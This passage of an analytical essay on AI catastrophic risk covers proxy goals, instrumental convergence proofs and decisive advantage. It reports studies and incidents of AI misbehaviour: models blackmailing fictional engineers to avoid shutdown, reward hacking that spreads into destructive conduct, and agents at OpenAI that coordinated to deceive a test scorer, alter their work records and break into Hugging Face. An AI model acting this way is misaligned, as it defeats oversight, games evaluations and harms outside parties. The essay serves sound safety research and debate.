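They also show that the true value will eventually fall below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, for any level of value, the states that are both achievable and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to push the true value below the given level. In the food example, the loss stops at 0 because the amount of water cannot fall any further.

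These conditions don't always hold. If food and water were perfect substitutes, the true value would be their sum, so every division of the budget would be worth 10 and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose the proxy included both goods but gave food slightly too much weight, by raising the amount of food to the power of 1.1 before multiplying it by the amount of water. The machine would choose about 5.24 units of food and 4.76 of water, and the true value would be 24.94, almost the maximum. The theorem applies when a goal completely omits something people care about and a machine pursues that goal without limit, so it doesn't show that every small error in values leads to disaster.

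Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted feature constant, but designers would have to do this even for features they hadn't thought of. Another is for people to revise the proxy as the world changes. This works in their model if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them revise the proxy.

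### Counting the goals that fit

In CoinRun, at least one unintended goal fitted the training as well as the intended one. According to the counting argument, this is normal and makes bad outcomes likely. Training only tests how a system behaves in the training cases, where many different goals would produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that gives helpful answers might want to help people, to please whoever is grading it, or to look helpful until it has other options. By this argument, most of the goals that fit are unintended, so the system will probably learn one of those.

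In a 2024 essay, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning, using the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network could learn a rule that labels every training photograph correctly but labels new photographs at random. Far more rules of this kind exist than rules that also get the new photographs right, so by counting, we would expect trained networks to fail on new photographs almost every time. In practice they usually succeed. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting the possible rules doesn't help predict which one training will find.

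Defenders of the argument reply that training favours some rules over others, roughly the simpler ones, and that a sensible count must give those rules more weight. This preference explains why networks can label new photographs correctly. But it leads to good values only if training favours the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues similarly say that whether a system learns a proxy depends mostly on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions over others. They expect proxies to often be easier to learn than the intended goal, because proxies are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

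Belrose and Pope are right that we can conclude little from the number of possible goals alone. But their example shows only that abilities often carry over to new cases, and in CoinRun the agent's abilities carried over while the intended goal did not. The same experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, because agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. This worked because the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate, whereas developers of a general-purpose system may not know all the goals it could learn instead of the intended one.

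Language models show the same ambiguity. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a statement of how a model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specs. As the counting argument assumes, the alignment examples did not determine the models' values on their own. But the choice of spec influenced which values the models learned, so developers need not leave the outcome to chance.

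### Models with many motives

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised another assumption behind the more pessimistic predictions, that an AI model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses all its actions as means to that goal. In his company's experience, models are psychologically much more complicated. They acquire a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the human writing used in pretraining, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model need not choose its methods solely by whether they would achieve its goals.

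Amodei thinks misalignment is a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. He expects training to produce many strange behaviours, some of them coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extinction because people eat animals.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with a hundred goals could be just as dangerous as one with a single goal, and that writers use the paperclip maximiser because a single goal is easier to explain. The proxy theorem supports this reply, because it applies whether a proxy counts one feature out of a hundred or 99. Other critics of Amodei expect the psychological complexity to disappear as models become more capable.

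The reply works less well against Amodei's point about methods. The theorem assumes a machine that will do whatever raises its score on the proxy. A person who wants many things but refuses to lie or steal doesn't behave like that, and a model with equally firm habits wouldn't either. Much therefore depends on whether highly capable models will consistently optimise for particular outcomes.

### Coherent or erratic

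In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model that answered at random would often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles were rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models they appeared less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

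No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed substantially. More reassuringly, they tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

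The experiment mostly measured answers to short questions, which may not predict how a model behaves when it can take actions. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show models actively resisting attempts to change their values.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is error that repeats, like that of a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. Variance is error that changes between attempts, like that of a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

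incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0, and one whose failures followed no pattern would score close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer reasoning went with more erratic errors but about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic ones on the hardest questions, although the second trend was noisy.

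The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

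Their results are evidence against assuming that greater capability automatically makes a system a steady optimiser, but they support the prediction only weakly. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more dependable. If bias² fell from 8 to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence would rise from 20 to 33 per cent even though both had fallen. Also, tasks that were hard for these 2025 models are often easy for later ones, and on easy tasks the larger models' errors became more consistent.

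The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe misspecified rewards did not meaningfully contribute to the errors. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will account for most of the remaining error as other errors shrink.

Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI replays fits this worry better than it fits the prediction of erratic failure. Even with every clarification in place, it attacked every time. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, such consistent failure is mostly bias.

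### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in many other areas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues further trained language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

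The educational examples are the most informative comparison because they also contained security flaws. This suggests that the wider change depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not on the flaws alone. Betley and colleagues called the wider change emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. Its researchers told a Claude model not to cheat, but trained it in environments from the company's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that it had come to see itself as a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling the model to exploit loopholes whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Cheating was then permitted, so it no longer implied that the model was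 bad.

This experiment combined both routes to unintended values. A faulty reward taught the model to cheat, and the model then generalised from cheating to worse behaviour. The results fit Amodei's account of personas better than the idea of a machine with a single goal. But they show that a modest flaw in training can affect much more of a model's behaviour than its developers expect.

### Whether good training carries over

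Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why, in tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models acted on their own using software tools. They think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

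The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

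Training on a very different set of examples achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant only advised them. This training also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although this material did not target blackmail.

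Training directly on scenarios like the tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer on the blackmail test than it was overall. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They say they cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

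Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes Kutasov and colleagues report, since some methods can work well in particular tests while training as a whole remains unreliable. The argument for existential risk requires only that training as a whole be unreliable. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder for developers to notice when training has gone wrong.

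## Why many different goals lead to power-seeking

A system with wrong values does not necessarily threaten humanity. The faulty grid controller does serious harm to one town but never tries to control anything beyond the grid. Step 3 of the argument therefore needs a reason to expect that systems with wrong values would seek power. The usual reason is that power helps with almost any goal. If that is right, people could predict, without knowing a capable system's ultimate goals, that it will seek more control.

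Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to have "basic drives" to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom reworked this early list into five instrumental goals and discussed many of the exceptions.

### Five things that help with most goals

A system can keep working on its goal for as long as it exists, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. That reason disappears if something else would do the job equally well. For example, a program whose goal is to block spam loses nothing if its operators replace it with a better filter that has the same goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself and move between machines, the survival of a particular copy may matter little, but the survival of its goal matters a lot.

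Keeping the same goal is useful because a system whose goal changes will stop working towards the old one. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he would be content afterwards. But an agent can gain by changing its goals when others can see them. If nobody will trade with an agent because it breaks promises whenever that benefits it, it could get better deals by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects goal preservation as an instrumental goal, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do, because the agent still has its old goal when it decides whether to accept a change.

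Better reasoning and more information help an agent choose well, whatever its goal. They also take time and energy, and some agents can do without them. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

With better technology, an agent can get more of what it wants from the same materials, but a technology that helps one agent may harm another. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have understood that the machines would make their skills worthless. Even an all-powerful world government might choose not to develop tools that would make rebellion easier.

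Finally, Bostrom argues that AIs with many different goals would seek more resources than they need to run, because advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. This would apply even to a machine with no social life, which would have no use for wealth as a source of status. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build better defences for it. The exceptions are agents that lack easy ways to gather resources, and agents whose rivals have already taken the available resources.

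A common objection is that this argument projects human ambition onto machines. Evolution often favoured people who sought power, and AI systems don't share that history. Carlsmith replies that the argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on human behaviour. He takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that training a system not to seek power may be fairly easy for developers who try, and nobody made such an effort during human evolution.

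### Power as a number

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced these intuitions with a definition and a proof. Its setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a new state and collects that state's reward. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents a goal.

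They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. V*(s) is the total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent could expect to collect from s if it made the best possible choices. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over many reward functions, weighted by their probability. The factor at the front turns the total into something like a reward per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

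Suppose an agent can either stop, which leads to one permanent outcome, or continue to a junction where it can choose any one of three other permanent outcomes. The reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has stopped can only get the reward for its one outcome, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single draw. An agent at the junction can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 0.75.

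Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the junction. A patient agent, one that ignores small rewards on the way, should therefore continue three times in four. This second result holds for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one, as long as all four rewards are drawn from it independently.

The agent in the example usually avoids stopping because it usually can't reach the outcome it wants most if it stops. The example doesn't give it any desire to keep existing.

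### What the theorem requires

The proof doesn't need independent random rewards. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. The 10 falls on the stop outcome in six of these and beyond the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' main theorem generalises this kind of count to any world in which four conditions hold:

1. The world has finitely many states and actions.
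2. The agent acts optimally, and judges its options by their average reward over the long run.
3. The larger set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.
4. The outcomes in these two sets share no states with any other lasting outcome that could be best for the agent.

Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, so it counts as a single lasting outcome. An agent that could reach several others will therefore avoid shutdown under most rearrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

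Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result is far from a forecast, since real agents rarely see the full state of the world and trained agents are rarely optimal. The paper includes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Its most alarming claim, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent only has to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Many imperfect decision-makers are retargetable. The assumption about rewards is harder to remove. Developers choose rewards for a purpose, but a count of possible rearrangements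 of rewards includes a vast number that nobody would ever use.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue certain things from the fact that those things would be useful to have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a research programme or a stockpile of computers, since gathering them would only delay the milk.

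Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He assigns a desirability to each complete way the world could turn out, assuming that these values are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are.

This result is compatible with the fork, though the two seem to conflict. Continuing had a three-to-one advantage there only because the agent could choose later among the three outcomes beyond the junction. If chance picked the outcome instead of the agent, continuing would be worth the average of three random rewards, while stopping would be worth a single one. The average is as likely to be higher as lower, so the advantage would disappear.

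Gallow therefore finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open. As Bostrom expected, he also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. He finds a third bias, which Bostrom did not list, towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a single certain outcome will often be either very good or very bad for the agent, while an act with many possible outcomes tends to average out near the middle. When there are at least three options, this makes the more certain act more likely to be the best, although the effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three acts 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

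In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Staying alive may even leave more to chance, if the agent is so new and disruptive that its presence makes the future harder to predict. A bias towards having more choices can therefore conflict with a bias towards leaving less to chance. In an exchange with a reader, Gallow admitted he had no idea which would be stronger when one option offered more choices but a less predictable future.

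He also said there that the natural objection is to how he spreads probabilities over desires, and his result does seem weakest there as a guide to real systems. An agent with desires chosen this way cares about every detail of the world separately, and is as likely to want a pebble moved left as a disease cured. Developers, by contrast, train systems to solve problems, make sales and write software, and money and computing power help with all of these. Gallow shows that rationality alone doesn't produce Bostrom's list. The list might still follow from rationality together with the sorts of goals that training tends to produce, but arguing for that requires saying what those goals are.

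### When more power is plainly better

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats an agent's position as a menu of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. A position with a larger menu gives the agent more power.

If an agent with unknown goals can choose between two sets of options, and the larger set includes everything in the smaller one and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set would let an agent improve its chances of getting whatever it might want, every agent with any preferences will choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. Survival nearly fits this pattern. An agent that survives can generally do nothing, which leads to much the same future as if it had been destroyed, but it also has other options.

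Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and the larger menu rarely includes everything on the smaller one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what agents with unknown goals choose. His proof compares the power to rule out an outcome with the power to make one more likely. In a version with four outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a one-third chance each, or raise one outcome's chance to one half, leaving the others with one-sixth each. The table gives the expected value of each option, counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

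| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes good, one bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome good, three bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. No single measure of which option gives "more power" predicts both agents' choices.

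This problem shrinks as the amount of power an agent could gain grows. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would face few trade-offs. Almost any agent would want to be in that position, unless it had to give up a lot to get there or its prospects were already very good. Tarsney concludes that the convergence argument is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals. The argument is therefore strongest for the systems described in the later steps of the chain, and weak for an ordinary chatbot.

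In Tarsney's sense, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as is the case with people and a misaligned system.

### How much power

Wanting some power is also different from wanting to take over the world, and the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that nation-states seek power without necessarily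 destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

Thorstad doubts that Turner and colleagues' theorem does much to establish this stronger claim. Avoiding shutdown would help a system that was already trying to take over, but a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that a system would try. Turner and colleagues also define power as just being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent trying to save the whales would seek too.

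He also constructs a case in which the theorem's counting favors the harmless option. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten lasting outcomes and the junction still had three, the agent's best outcome would lie in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. By the theorem's reasoning, designers could make AI safe by adding pointless options to the off switch. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and the fact that shutdown is only one state was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

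Thorstad is right that counting states proves little, since the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. But this objection doesn't apply to the informal argument, which doesn't rely on counting. An agent that wants to cure a disease can't do so from Dreamland or while switched off.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent isn't likely to do something just because most rearrangements of its goals would favour it. A man who would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her would prefer to rob her if the values he places on those two options were swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime. But the extra options don't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a well-trained AI, and that even quite imperfect moral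 learning would be enough for it to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

The dispute therefore returns to whether training reliably gives systems a strong aversion to harming people. If it does, convergence on power-seeking is no great danger. But moral learning may not be enough, as Mythos 5 usually recognised that its attack would hurt a real person and went ahead anyway.

### Goals that fit the training

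Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to include training in the mathematics. They assume that an agent learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was the best possible. In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would qualify. Training constrains the rewards only for states the agent visited, so any rearrangement of the rewards for other states fits the training just as well.

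The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or continue. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If there are n states it can revisit, and it is patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements. With three such states, the fraction is three-quarters, as at the fork.

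Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on two of the assumptions they list. The first, which Belrose and Pope attacked, is that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it. The second is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. That is an extreme case, since a coding assistant at work meets users, files and instructions much like those in its training. The result still shows that good behaviour in training doesn't logically rule out a motive to resist shutdown elsewhere. How often the motive appears depends on how systems generalise, and the experiments on Claude models suggest that systems generalise neither at random nor dependably.

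*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that training could strengthen goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals that motivated it.

### Goals that escape the argument

Short-term goals give the least reason to seek lasting power. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation depends on the agent having a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that cares only about the next minute gains nothing from a plan that wouldn't produce results until next year. But an agent with a deadline could still take drastic action before it. The milk-fetching machine, for example, may have a reason to run a red light even though it has no reason to seek lasting power.

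A limited goal does not by itself stop an AI from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check that there really are 32, and keep checking. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent sees no drawback to checking, it has no reason to stop. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The next check adds 0.9 percentage points and the one after that adds 0.09. If the agent counts the effort of each check as a loss equal to half a percentage point of certainty, it will make one more and stop. A small target therefore protects people only if the agent also counts further effort as a drawback or is willing to accept being "sure enough".

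An easily satisfied agent may have little to gain from power, but only while its prospects are good. If its operators announce that they will retrain it to want something else, for example, it may then have a reason to resist.

Some goals concern the agent's own conduct. A system strongly averse to lying or seizing control may avoid power even when power would be useful. Tarsney remarks that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. But developers do know something about their systems, because they can train them to be averse to power. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

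Developers could try to build only systems with goals of these kinds. But a system managing a year-long project needs goals that extend over a year, and users don't want an assistant that gives up at the first obstacle. Even an agent with a small, short-term goal can go to extremes if the goal is impossible to achieve.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI attacked an outside company, apparently to pass a test. OpenAI was evaluating its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent proves it has broken into a practice target by retrieving a piece of data called the "flag". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI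 safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that the company called its "highly-persistent internal model". Each agent was meant to work in isolation. Some were unintentionally given impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit turned out not to be exploitable. These agents in particular began looking for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and improvised a message board. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

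According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours they had a cheat that could produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the cheat would have worked.

The agents spent most of their remaining effort on a problem that did not exist. They organised large projects to deceive the scorer or alter the records of what they had done. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of whom delegated parts of the work. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. About 700 agents took part, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They took part even though they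 recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI asked it the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. The agents had been running without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

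### Convergence or a habit of cheating

The incident supports part of the convergence claim. Agents with many different tasks pursued the same intermediate aims: information about the scorer, access to more computer systems, help from other agents, and control over the records that would decide their scores. Nobody had told them to seek any of these. Information and resources are both on Bostrom's list, and in their written reasoning the agents often described the attack as a way to get a passing score. METR's picture of that reasoning is fairly detailed but imperfect. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, though they describe these tools as often unreliable.

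However, although the agents had different tasks, almost all of them seem to have had the same final goal, which was to pass the same test. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with goals as different as maximising paperclips and calculating the digits of pi. The attack shows that a modest goal can lead agents far outside their task, but it provides little evidence about how wide a range of goals would do so.

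The agents sought access because it might help them deceive the scorer, and METR does not describe a bid for lasting control. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group, which is odd if an agent cares only about its own score. Part of the explanation is that some of these agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

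OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a large budget of time and computation. Forlini reports that the hardest 22 per cent of tasks accounted for 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. We would expect this from Gallow's point about costs and alternatives. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of solving its task honestly has little reason to risk an elaborate fraud. If it can't solve the task honestly, even a fraud that will probably fail is a better option, unless the agent cares about not committing fraud. Avoiding impossible tasks would remove some of the temptation, but developers can't always recognise them in advance. The experts who built ExploitGym had only suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible.

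The role of training for persistence is less clear. The name "highly-persistent internal model" describes how the model behaves but doesn't establish what caused the attack. A system that keeps trying after every ordinary method has failed will spend more time on extraordinary ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and neither account compares otherwise identical models with more and less of this training. OpenAI did report that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", which suggests that training strengthened at least one of the behaviors involved.

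That finding also fits Forlini's description of the episode as an extended form of reward hacking. If cheating had often been rewarded during training, the agents may have learned to cheat persistently, without working out afresh that information and access are useful for almost any goal. Both explanations could be true, since the agents could have learned to aim at cheating and then reasoned about how to do it. They suggest different remedies, though. Better rewards might stop a habit of cheating, but power would still be useful to a system that had some other goal people didn't intend.

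## What makes an advantage decisive

A system that seeks power won't necessarily get much of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into one company's computers, which is far from controlling the world. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs its own reason to think that misaligned systems could become strong enough to overcome everyone who tried to stop them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for this degree of strength. A project has one if its technology and other resources are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", even if it never uses them that way. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a system that could defeat any single country but would lose to an alliance doesn't have one.

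Many large leads fall short of this standard. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit about four months before the United States did, but this gave it no control over anyone. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on about nine in ten personal computers, but the American government could still sue the company. Even military superiority may not be enough. The United States had the world's strongest armed forces in 2021, when the Taliban retook Afghanistan.

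A decisive advantage also differs from a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-maker holds the highest power. The holder of a decisive advantage could create a singleton, but countries could also create one by treaty without any of them being ahead.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests that it may have had a decisive advantage in those years, or could have gained one by building many more bombs and threatening to destroy any rival's weapons programme.

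The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. By Bostrom's definition, the American monopoly on atomic bombs was at most an opportunity to build a decisive advantage.

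The American government did not take that opportunity. In 1946, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might hold back even if it could take over the world, including the cost, uncertainty about the result, and disagreement among its members. An AI system whose goals always benefited from more resources, and whose copies all agreed, would have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

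The government also had less time than it thought. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence analysts still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

### Turning months into multiples

A four-year lead would matter much more in a field that advanced faster. Suppose that capability doubles every d months, and that a rival follows the same path as the leader but L months behind. At any moment the leader has completed L/d more doublings than the rival, so:

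leader's capability / rival's capability = 2<sup>L/d</sup>

For a lead of six months, the formula gives these ratios:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3.5 months | 3.3 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from METR's measurements of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models on coding tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) gives a range of four to seven months. At those rates, a six-month lead means a time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

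These ratios are hard to interpret, because being able to do tasks three times as long doesn't make a system three times as powerful. Suppose that each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating. A program 1.4 times as fast as its opponent would be rated 30 points higher and could expect to win about 54 per cent of games, counting a draw as half a win, which is barely an advantage. A program 64 times as fast would be rated 360 points higher and could expect to win about 89 per cent. In a game of pure chance, extra speed wouldn't help either program.

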